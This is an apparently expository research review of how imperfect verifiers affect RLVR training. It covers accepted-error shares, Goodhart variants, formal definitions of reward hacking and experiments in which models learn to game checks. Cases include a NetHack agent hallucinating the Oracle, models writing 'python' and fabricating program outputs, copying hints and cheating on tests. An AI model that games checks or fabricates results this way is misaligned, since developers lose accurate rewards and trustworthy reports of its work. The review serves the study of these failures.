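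For a pass/fail check, the cap on a task is the same at every budget, so we can estimate the cap by having an oracle judge a modest number of passing outputs. But on hard tasks, a small sample may contain no passing outputs. In the two-task example, five attempts produce a passing output on only 23% of the hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per HumanEval task from Cohere's weakest model, Command Light, and found no passing program for a substantial fraction of the tasks.

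When the check is pass/fail, forecasts can still be fairly accurate if the developer has labels and assumes a typical spread of task difficulty, though the theorem of Dorner and colleagues rules out a guarantee. Using 8 to 64 labeled samples per CodeContests task, Iyengar's method predicted the success rate for up to 8,192 draws with an average error of about two points. It did worse than extending the curve when the system returned the highest-scoring output, where the rare outputs matter most.

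### Gains below the cap, and ways to raise it

Resampling is still useful when there is a cap. In the 20/10/70 example, it raises the chance of a correct output from 20% to 67%. When accepted errors are rare, a partial check is almost as good as a perfect one for a moderate number of draws. Iyengar shows that with N draws, the loss relative to a perfect check is at most N times the probability that a draw is an accepted error. If that probability is 0.1%, the loss over 20 draws is at most two percentage points.

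Measured gains can also be large. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate many responses and then check them itself. Performance kept improving as they scaled this up, and the model overtook o1-Preview, an early reasoning model.

These gains level off in other experiments. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B chose among its own answers to programming problems, and using more compute to choose eventually brought little improvement. On competition mathematics, its choices were well short of what an oracle would have achieved with the same answers. But a better way of comparing answers raised peak accuracy on the mathematics problems by 8 points, so the plateau was partly due to the selection method.

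A better model also raises the cap, since it produces more correct outputs for each wrong one that passes the check. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately for each of a set of hard programming problems. One version of the model wrote related practice problems, each with a reference program, and another version learned to solve them. The training never used the target problem's tests. Accuracy rose by 35 percentage points with no check on the final programs. Drawing more samples from the original model helped mainly when the check was strong.

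The training made almost no difference on problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time. With the strongest checks, resampling did slightly better than the training on these problems, because it could still find the rare correct program. So this alternative also fails on the hard tasks, where most of the harm from resampling against a weak check occurs.

A developer can also collect several passing outputs and check whether they agree. Yoshiyama and colleagues tested a method that runs the passing programs on the same inputs, groups those that behave alike and returns one from the largest group. It worked very well when the correct programs formed the model's most common group, and much less well when they didn't. In the two-task example, if all the wrong outputs that pass on a task behave alike, voting over many passing outputs raises accuracy on the easy task from 98%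 to almost 100% but lowers it on the hard task from 20% to almost zero. The average falls from 59% to about 50%.

Returning the highest-scoring output also has mixed results. The share of correct answers among top-scoring outputs can be higher or lower than the share among all outputs that pass. Iyengar tested a score that combines the verdicts of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it gave about 43%, worse than a single call to a judge.

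A second check raises the cap if, among the outputs that passed the first, it rejects a larger fraction of the wrong ones than of the correct ones. In the 20/10/70 example, a second check that rejected half of the wrong outputs that passed the first and no correct outputs would raise the cap from 67% to 80%.

Repeating the original check may also help if its verdicts vary. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. On GPQA, the vote raised the average cap from 57% to 64%. On MATH-500, the average cap stayed at 72%, though the cap fell on 61% of questions. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight available judges, so a majority vote usually accepted them.

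## The view that optimization moves outputs into the gap

The least optimistic of the three views is that training can raise the accepted-error share, q, so far that the model's reward goes up while its correctness goes down. The cap on resampling holds because resampling doesn't change the mix of passing outputs, but training can change it. A model whose passing outputs were mostly correct at first could end up with mostly wrong ones.

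RLVR rewards correct outputs and accepted errors equally, so the view needs a mechanism that would move q. Moya and colleagues propose one for a fixed check that never rejects a correct output. They replace the noisy steps of real training with gradient flow, a smooth path that always moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Correctness can fall along this path even though acceptance cannot.

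### When correctness falls

If p is the share of all outputs that pass, the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). Its rate of change has two parts:

change in correctness = (1 − q) × (change in p) − p × (change in q)

The share of correct outputs increases as acceptance rises and decreases as q rises. Moya and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 follows from this equation. Reward rises while correctness falls at some stage of training if and only if, at some moment, p × (change in q) is larger than (1 − q) × (change in p).

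Therefore, q can grow without reducing correctness. Suppose training starts from the 20/10/70 example and continues until every output passes. If q rises from one third to one half, correctness still improves from 20% to 50%. Correctness ends below 20% only if q rises above 80%.

The same increase in q reduces correctness more late in training, when p is higher. When p is 30% and q is one third, each extra point of p adds about 0.67 points of correctness and each extra point of q subtracts 0.3, so correctness falls only if q rises more than twice as fast as p. When p is 90% and q is still one third, each extra point of q subtracts 0.9 points, and correctness falls if q rises three quarters as fast as p. A developer who sees correctness improve early in training can't assume it will keep improving.

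### Hack bias and leakage

Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for q to grow. For each group of outputs, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call this direction g for correct outputs, h for accepted errors and n for rejected outputs. The direction in which training moves the model is then

p(1 − p) × [(g − n) + q(h − g)]

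The term g − n favors correct outputs over rejected ones. The term h − g favors accepted errors over correct outputs, and its weight is q because accepted errors make up that share of the rewarded outputs. To see what this does to q, take the inner product with h − g. (An inner product is positive if two directions broadly agree and negative if they oppose each other.) The result is

change in log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|²]

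The accepted-error share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call q|h − g|² the hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can lead to more accepted errors. The model produces its own training examples, and the more accepted errors they include, the more training reinforces such errors.

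The correctness-to-hack leakage is (h − g)·(g − n). It is positive if the change that favors correct outputs over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct outputs. This might happen in programming if most rejected programs are serious attempts with a small mistake, while the accepted errors are short programs with the expected answers written in. The rejected programs then resemble the correct ones, so training that makes the rejected programs less probable also holds back the correct ones, and the short programs gain. If the rejected programs resemble the accepted errors instead, leakage is negative and works against the hack bias.

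### One correct output, one accepted error and one rejected output

The simplest case is a single task with three possible outputs, one from each group. A softmax policy gives each output an adjustable score and makes its probability proportional to e^score. Here the direction h − g raises the accepted error's score by one and lowers the correct output's score by one, so |h − g|² is 2. The direction g − n raises the correct output's score and lowers the rejected output's. The two directions disagree about the correct output and share nothing else, so leakage is −1. The formula reduces to

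change in log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The share of accepted errors among passing outputs therefore grows only if it starts above one half.

In the 20/10/70 example, p is 0.3 and q is one third, so the right side is −0.07 and q falls. Swapping the first two numbers, to give 10% correct outputs and 20% accepted errors, makes the right side +0.07, so q rises. The table shows the values the equations give over time from both starting points.

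| Outputs that pass | Correct, from 20/10/70 | q, from 20/10/70 | Correct, from 10/20/70 | q, from 10/20/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 20.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
| 75% | 57.9% | 22.7% | 17.1% | 77.3% |
| 90% | 75.1% | 16.5% | 14.9% | 83.5% |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.6% | 6.5% | 93.4% |

The same check, applied to the same kind of model, produces a nearly perfect model in one case and a nearly useless one in the other. In the second case, correctness rises from 10% to about 17%, then falls, dropping below 10% only near the end, when more than 90% of outputs pass.

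This conflicts with the equation of Rad and colleagues, in which correctness always improves while Youden's index J is positive. In the second case, correctness is already falling when 90% of outputs pass, though J is still about 0.12. Their equation differs because it gives every wrong output the same chance of passing. GRPO's normalization doesn't remove the conflict, because on a single task it changes only the average speed along this path. With a deterministic check, a positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that correctness will improve.

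On the other hand, the three-output case is mildly reassuring, though it assumes that each output has its own score. Under that assumption, q falls if most of the outputs that pass at the start are correct, so a developer with a reasonable model and a reasonable check would seem to be safe.

### Errors that pass on many tasks

A language model uses the same parameters to produce all its outputs, so an update on one task changes its behavior on others. If a trick such as copying a number from the question passes on many tasks, training on each of them reinforces it, while a correct solution may help only with its own task.

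A small extension of the three-output case shows how much this matters. Suppose there are K tasks with the same mix of outputs. Each has its own correct output with its own score, but one trick passes on all of them and has a single score. Training maximizes the average reward. The trick's score then rises at a rate proportional to its probability, while each correct output's score rises at a rate proportional to its probability divided by K. The accepted-error share grows if

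q > 1/(K + 1)

This threshold is one half with one task, one third with two, about 9% with ten, and 1% with 99.

Suppose ten tasks each start with 20% of outputs correct, 10% wrong but accepted, and 70% rejected. If each task has its own accepted error, 75% of outputs are correct by the time 90% pass. If all ten tasks share the same accepted error, the correct share rises only from 20% to 22%, then falls to 6% by the time 90% of outputs pass, and the other 84% repeat that error. The check and the starting mix are the same in both cases.

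Sharing can also favor correct methods. If one correct method solves all K tasks and each accepted error works on only one, the threshold rises to K/(K + 1), which is about 91% for ten tasks. If one accepted error also works on every task, the threshold returns to one half. Much of what a model learns from practice in programming or mathematics probably carries over between problems, so whether sharing favors errors depends on whether they carry over better than correct methods do.

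Moya and colleagues tested the effect of shared parameters in a simulation with eight tasks. Each task had 16 correct outputs, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected outputs, and four parameters controlled the probabilities of all the outputs. At the start, two-thirds of the outputs passed. When accepted errors initially made up 10% of the passing outputs, training improved correctness. When they made up 30%, their share grew even though they were a minority, and correctness rose at first and then declined. At 50%, correctness declined from the start. A small neural network that learned its own representation of the outputs showed the same three patterns.

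They then varied only the rejected outputs. A single feature separated accepted errors, which averaged +1, from correct outputs, which averaged −1. When the rejected outputs averaged −0.5, accepted errors needed an initial share of more than 25% to grow. When the rejected outputs averaged −1.5, below the average for correct outputs, accepted errors could grow from any share, and correctness soon fell. When they averaged +0.5, the threshold was 75%, and correctness and acceptance rose together from an initial share of 30%. Moya and colleagues built these features by hand to control the two forces, so the simulation shows that the forces can act as the formula predicts, but not how often they do in real models.

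The researchers also gave a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, a task in which the same trick would pass the check on every prompt. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the check looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed and was always wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mix of 30% correct outputs, 30% wrong outputs that passed and 40% wrong outputs that failed. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, 99.4% of its outputs on test prompts passed and 2.2% were correct. The experiment deliberately favors the trick, which is simple, always available and as common as the correct answer in the training examples.

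Some evidence suggests that tricks learned in training also carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three models in an artificial environment and then gave them programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website. Depending on the model, 10% to 14% of the programs that passed the visible tests counted as cheating.

### Goodhart's law for a pass-or-fail check

The idea that a measure can fail when it is optimized is much older than RLVR. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, can observe only a proxy for it, and accepts every state in which the proxy reaches some threshold. A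 partial verifier fits this description, with correctness as the goal and a pass as the threshold.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for favorable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The equivalent for a pass-or-fail check is that some outputs pass by luck. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 40% of the four-option questions on a test and guesses the rest. It passes on 55% of the questions. If the aim was to reward working out the answer, 15 of every 55 passes are accepted errors.

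*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because one can estimate the noise and correct for it. Here a developer who knows the rate of lucky guesses can calculate that q is about 27%. More resampling would make the problem worse with a score, but it doesn't here because the pass mark is fixed. Training may even reduce the problem, as it can with other random errors.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. How bad the results can get depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a score as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, a higher score is still a sign of a better result, though a weaker one than it appears. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large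 values of the goal, then among the highest scores, higher ones go with worse results.

A binary check has no extreme scores. Its highest reward is 1, and a check on order gives that reward to both a correct sorting program and one that returns the empty list. The extremal case arises instead when the outputs shift. Suppose a developer collects 100 sorting programs written by people and finds that 80 are correct, 18 leave the list out of order and 2 lose duplicate items. The check on order passes 82 of these programs, and only 2 of the 82 are wrong. It works well here partly because people rarely write a function that returns the empty list. Training can make such functions common, and the figure of 2 in 82 then no longer applies.

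Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of failure, in which someone oversimplifies a relationship seen in a limited range, from a change of regime, in which the relationship differs between regions. Their example of the latter is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The answer checker that accepts off-by-one answers only from 10,000 upward fails in the same way, and a developer who tested it only on small numbers would not notice.

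Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy or something that influences it in a way that breaks the proxy's connection to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case for learned rewards. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length produces long answers that are no more informative.

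An optimizer can pass a partial verifier by producing the feature it checks for without producing a correct output. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment by Klissarov and colleagues with NetHack, a dungeon game. The agent had to travel several levels down to find a character called the Oracle, and the check was whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. In ordinary play, this happens only when the agent has reached the Oracle. The trained agent instead stayed on the first level and looked for a yellow mold, a monster that let it hallucinate. While it was hallucinating, another creature could look like the Oracle, and the check passed. The agent passed the check 40% of the time, and the researchers were surprised by how good the result looked. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had never found this trick, so a check can have a gap even if no one has seen it exploited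 in years of use.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that has its own goal and responds to the regulator's choice of proxy. In the standard illustration, a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras for the reward. For a test suite, the equivalent is a producer that finds out what the tests expect and writes a program to satisfy them, such as a lookup table. The causal variant needs no knowledge of the check, since an agent can stumble on a feature that earns reward. In the adversarial variant, the producer deliberately tries to pass the check, so the wrong outputs that pass can be ones that random search would almost never reach.

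In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because the models of the time were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. Recent training runs give more reason to expect it. The *Avalon-M1* team (2026) audited its training tasks before starting and still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during the run. Some public programming environments leaked information that a producer could exploit. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and two left the official solution where the model could find it. Some of the fixes were for tasks that were simply broken. A copied official solution is also correct, so passing it is not an error, though it rewards the model for looking for the answer instead of working it out.

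Manheim and Garrabrant point out that one failure can belong to several variants. The NetHack trick had a causal mechanism, but it also involved a shift to outputs that earlier agents had never produced. Distinguishing the variants is still useful because their remedies differ. Estimating the rate of lucky passes deals with the regressional variant, and measuring q again on the current model's outputs deals with the shift. Neither remedy removes a trick that the model has already learned, and a producer that aims at the check can also adapt to its next version.

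### The formal definition of reward hacking

Proposition 3.1 builds on a definition from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a policy any rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and compare the reward that training uses with the true reward that the designer wants. The two are hackable if there is a pair of policies, A and B, such that

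reward(A) < reward(B) and true reward(A) > true reward(B)

Moving from A to B raises the training reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, increasing the training reward can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the reward covers only the attic and bedroom, a worse choice of rooms never earns more than a better one. If it covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would be better off with those two clean. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe, but small changes to what it leaves out can make it unsafe.

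Whether a partial verifier is hackable depends on which policies are allowed. If each model gives one fixed output to a single task, no pair of models is hackable, because the check never gives a wrong output a higher reward than a correct one. With two tasks, a hackable pair exists. One model solves the first task and fails the check on the second, so it gets one pass and one correct answer. The other produces accepted errors on both, so it gets two passes and no correct answers. Randomness makes a hackable pair possible even on a single task. A model that is correct half the time and otherwise rejected passes 50% of the time, while one that always produces the accepted error passes 100% of the time.

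Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all random policies are allowed, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant. Excluding policies with a low reward, or policies that behave very randomly, doesn't change the result. So every partial verifier is hackable if the task has at least one correct output, one wrong output that passes and one that fails.

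Nearly every check is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, so hackability can't be used to tell good checks from bad ones. They concede that the definition is "arguably too strict", since it counts a pair of policies even if training would never move from one to the other. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to hacking in five. A hackable check may therefore never be hacked, and Proposition 3.1 addresses the narrower question of whether training actually passes through a pair that the definition counts.

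Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less demanding definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. It applies only to rewards that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the 20/10/70 example, the reference policy is correct 20% of the time, and any policy that always passes maximizes the reward. Such a policy does worse than the reference if its q is above 80% and better if it is below. The definition matches what a developer cares about, but with a pass-or-fail check, more than one policy can maximize the reward, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches.

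### From a local condition to a whole training run

The main objection to this view is that Proposition 3.2 is local. It gives the direction in which q moves at the model's current parameters. The directions g, h and n change as the model changes, so a share that is growing now may shrink later. Moya and colleagues acknowledge this. In the three-output case, the local condition determines the outcome because the threshold is always one half and q can only move away from it. With shared parameters, the threshold can move during training. It can also lie below 0, so that errors grow from any share, or above 1, so that they never grow.

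Their equations also leave out much of what happens in practice, including random sampling, large steps, adaptive optimizers and penalties. In the eight-task simulation, finite steps changed the results by only about one percentage point even at the highest learning rate, but those steps used exact averages over all outputs rather than random samples. The analysis also averages over tasks, so correctness can fall on some tasks while it rises overall. If the check rejects some correct outputs, correctness can also fall because training removes those outputs.

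Even so, nothing in the objective lowers q after it has risen, at any point in the run. Once every output passes, training stops at whatever q it has reached, and the developer could not tell from the check's verdicts that q had risen.

A KL penalty for leaving the starting model can limit the damage, because it limits how far the model moves in any direction. Moya and colleagues show that, along the penalized path from the starting model, the probability of accepted errors changes by at most

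√((increase in acceptance) / 2β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. In the 20/10/70 example, acceptance can increase by at most 0.7. With β at 0.2, the limit is above 1, so it excludes nothing. To guarantee by this formula that accepted errors rise by no more than 10 percentage points, β would have to be 35. The ideal model under such a heavy penalty would pass 30.6% of the time, compared with 30% before training. Lighter penalties may work well in practice, since the formula allows for the worst case, but a penalty heavy enough for the guarantee leaves almost no room for the model to learn.

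## Whether the model can reproduce the verifier's errors

The optimistic view is based on experiments with random errors, which a model can't learn to cause. The other two views assume a check that repeats its mistakes. If such a check accepts every output that contains a certain word, a model can pass by writing that word. The damage depends on the word and the model.

### An arithmetic task with planted errors

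Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so the researchers started with a perfect check and added errors to it. This let them track both the reward and the true accuracy throughout training.

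The two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, initially solved about a fifth of the problems. Training lasted 500 steps and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems, with four outputs per problem. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 further problems.

| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact check | 85.6% | 93.5% |
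| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic rejections of correct answers caused delay, in which accuracy rises more slowly than in clean training but ends near the same level. They count OLMo's result with random rejections as delay, although it ended 13.5 points short. The tolerance and the word "Certainly" caused a plateau, and "python" caused a collapse.

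The plateau occurs because the check eventually passes nearly every output. The false positive rate under the tolerance was close to 1 by about step 50. The advantages within a group were then zero, so the model received no training signal to become more exact.

The "python" result is hard to reconcile with the theory based on Youden's index J. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse even when the false positive rate is very low at the start. J is then close to 1, so the theory predicts that the model will learn almost as well as it would with a perfect check.

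The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because the models learned more than the words. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, which was mostly correct. With "python", it wrote a short program and then made up the program's output, since it could not run code. In one example, it made up an output of −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637.

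Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, meaning the word or phrase that makes the check accept an output, it is

C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain t

where the true advantage is the one GRPO would compute with a perfect check. Suppose one of four outputs for a problem is correct. The correct output has a true advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct output and one wrong output has a conditional advantage of +0.58. A phrase that appears only in two wrong outputs has −0.58.

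To test whether this predicts the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word trigger phrase that had appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before training. Four of the runs showed the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
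| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads even if it is fairly rare, because training on correct answers also makes the phrase more common. This leads to a plateau. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage causes a collapse if it is common at the start. One example is "Reason step by", which comes from the instructions in the prompt. The trained model repeated the prompt instead of answering. If such a phrase is rarer at the start, it tends to disappear, probably because correct outputs earn the same reward and are more common.

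Gupta and Joshi describe the loss of accuracy as following conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, a formula that Egashira and colleagues do not state. The formula fits these runs poorly, because the product for "reason step by" is only about twice the product for "let me verify", yet one run collapsed and the other was almost unharmed. A relationship closer to a threshold seems more likely.

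Neither quantity is easy to use in practice. A developer would need an oracle to compute conditional advantage, and would also need to know the trigger. The experiment with phrases covered one model, one task and a narrow range of frequencies.

### A smaller gap that does more harm

If the correct answer is 100, a two-sided 10% tolerance accepts answers from 90 to 110, while a one-sided tolerance might accept only those from 100 to 110. Egashira and colleagues found that the one-sided tolerance led to lower accuracy than the two-sided one, especially for OLMo, even though it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and had a lower false positive rate at the start.

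They suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the model towards overestimates or underestimates. An imprecise model passes most reliably if it aims for the middle of the accepted range, which is 100 (the correct answer) for the two-sided tolerance and 105 (a wrong answer) for the one-sided tolerance. So a developer who adds a condition to a check can end up with a worse model, even though the condition removes half of the gap.

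### The same error with different models

Whether a model can reproduce an error depends on the model as well as the check. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the "python" error did no harm because the model never wrote the word. But accepting answers within a tolerance did more harm than before, causing a collapse at every setting except the strictest, 0.01%. They think this was because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

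Some features that cause wrong outputs to pass are hard for a model to produce reliably. In one test, the check accepted any output whose length fell within a certain range. This error is fully systematic, but the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3, and in most settings the error only delayed training. Wider ranges did more harm, as did ranges near 300, which is close to the model's average output length under clean training.

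Triggers that work only some of the time also do less damage. When "python" earned a false pass 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not learn to use the trigger, and accuracy was close to that of clean training. Training at that rate still favors correct outputs, as it does with random errors.

Models can also learn to avoid a systematic error. In the most extreme test, the check rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive text that made the language detector err. Training was slower but didn't collapse, because an output still had to be correct to pass. By contrast, a model that reproduces a false positive can pass without solving the problem.

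### Occasional use of an oracle

Training for longer doesn't fix a plateau or a collapse, so Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the flawed check with the exact one on some training steps. Using the exact check on one step in ten turned a plateau into a delay. With "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact check on every second step.

In most of these runs, the model kept using the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed check then passed every output and provided no training signal, so the model learned almost entirely from the steps with the exact check. A plateau is therefore fairly easy to repair if a developer can use an exact check for a tenth of the training. A collapse is much harder to repair, and the developer may not know in advance which to expect.

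### Wrong reference answers from the model itself

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang studied an error that a model can reproduce without learning any trick. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems whose reference answers were the model's own past mistakes, so the check rewarded the model for repeating them.

An earlier study that used the same data reported MATH-500 accuracy within 5% of that from clean training. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong reference answers and found that 8 were correct. They rechecked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro and a second model as judge, checked samples by hand, and removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems.

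Compared with clean training, training on these problems lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500 and by 10.0 and 8.5 points on two groups of competition problems, AIME and AMC. It did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. But the average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct reference answers, because the model already tended to give the wrong answers that the check now accepted. When both models had several attempts, the trained model also solved fewer problems than the untrained one, by up to 6.1 points.

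A loss of 9 points is far smaller than the loss from "python", probably because each wrong reference answer passes on only one problem, while the word "python" passes on all of them. A model that learns to repeat a wrong reference answer therefore gains little on other problems. This matches the calculation for shared tricks in the previous section, so how far an error carries over between tasks seems to matter as much as whether the model can reproduce it.

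Errors that a model cannot reproduce are not always safer than errors it can. Zhu and Kang also replaced the reference answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The model could not predict these numbers, yet its accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This may be because almost every output failed, so when one output in a group of 16 matched by chance, GRPO gave it an advantage of about +3.9. Training would then have strongly reinforced a few arbitrary outputs.

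Their third experiment used mistakes that people had made. The task was to translate questions into database queries, and 372 of the 600 training examples (62%) needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. A wrong reference answer usually makes the check reject correct outputs as well as accept wrong ones, so neither this experiment nor the one with the model's own mistakes isolates the effect of accepting wrong outputs.

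### Whether structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors determines the kind of outcome, and the error rate determines how large the loss is within that kind. By structure, they mainly mean whether the model can learn to trigger the error. The arithmetic experiments support this strongly. Qwen lost 3.4 points with a check that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 85 points with a check that rarely erred at first but always accepted "python".

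The survey also reports this pattern when language models act as judges, where nobody planted the weaknesses. In one study, a judge tended to approve answers that began with stock phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, training on mathematics problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a model finds a trigger depends partly on chance.

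The survey's third category, systematic errors that a model can't exploit, is less convincing. Gupta and Joshi say that such errors reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, and they include the wrong reference answers from Zhu and Kang. But Zhu and Kang attribute the loss of accuracy to the model repeating its own mistakes, which earned it much higher rewards. The wrong reference answers fit this category better if "exploit" means using one trick on many tasks. The category also includes a study of flawed unit tests, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which the amount of reward for wrong programs stayed flat during training.

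An experiment by Cai and colleagues fits the claim poorly, because errors that the model couldn't trigger still left it less accurate than before training. Their software accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the format. It selected which verdicts to reverse by hashing the problem and the output, which gives a number that is fixed for a given text but practically unpredictable. The model therefore had no trigger to learn for the false positives, and J was positive for both formats. Even so, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. Adjusting the updates for the error rates raised accuracy after training to between 31% and 32%.

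Real checks fall between the extremes of independent and perfectly correlated errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight outputs by Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored by rule-based mathematics checkers. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and about zero for answers with units.

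Xin cautions that shared difficulty could explain part of this, since all eight outputs answer the same problem. Errors can also occur together without the model being able to trigger them. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole groups, the errors within each group were perfectly correlated but did less harm than reversing the rewards for individual programs.

### Which conflicts the survey resolves

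Some work claims that an imperfect verifier is good enough, and other work claims that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi point out that these claims are compatible, because the first concerns randomly reversed verdicts and the second concerns wrong answers that the model tends to produce. Corrections for noisy rewards have a mixed record for the same reason. They work when errors depend only on whether an output is correct. Zhu and Kang found that such a correction made almost no difference when half of the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, even when they supplied the true error rate.

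Advice conflicts on whether to choose the check that maximizes the share of accepted outputs that are correct or the one that maximizes J, which can be different checks. Researchers also disagree about why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

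The evidence depends heavily on one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, the models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pair of model and judge. The survey found no training studies of checks on agents, which carry out long tasks with tools.

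The arithmetic study avoids some of these problems, since its questions were newly generated and OLMo is not a Qwen model. But Gupta and Joshi take their distinction between random and systematic errors from that study, so it isn't independent support for their claim. The study shows that the structure of errors can matter more than their rate, but it can't show how often real checks have errors with the harmful structure.

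### Measuring a real check during training

A developer could find out whether a model can reproduce a particular check's errors by measuring those errors on the model's own outputs as training proceeds. A test on a fixed set of outputs would miss both the spread of "python" and the saturation of the tolerance. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false positive and false negative rates at the start and end of training, alongside an oracle's score. They note that for checks with a reference answer, it is still a hypothesis that errors grow as the model changes, and the evidence for it comes mainly from outside training.

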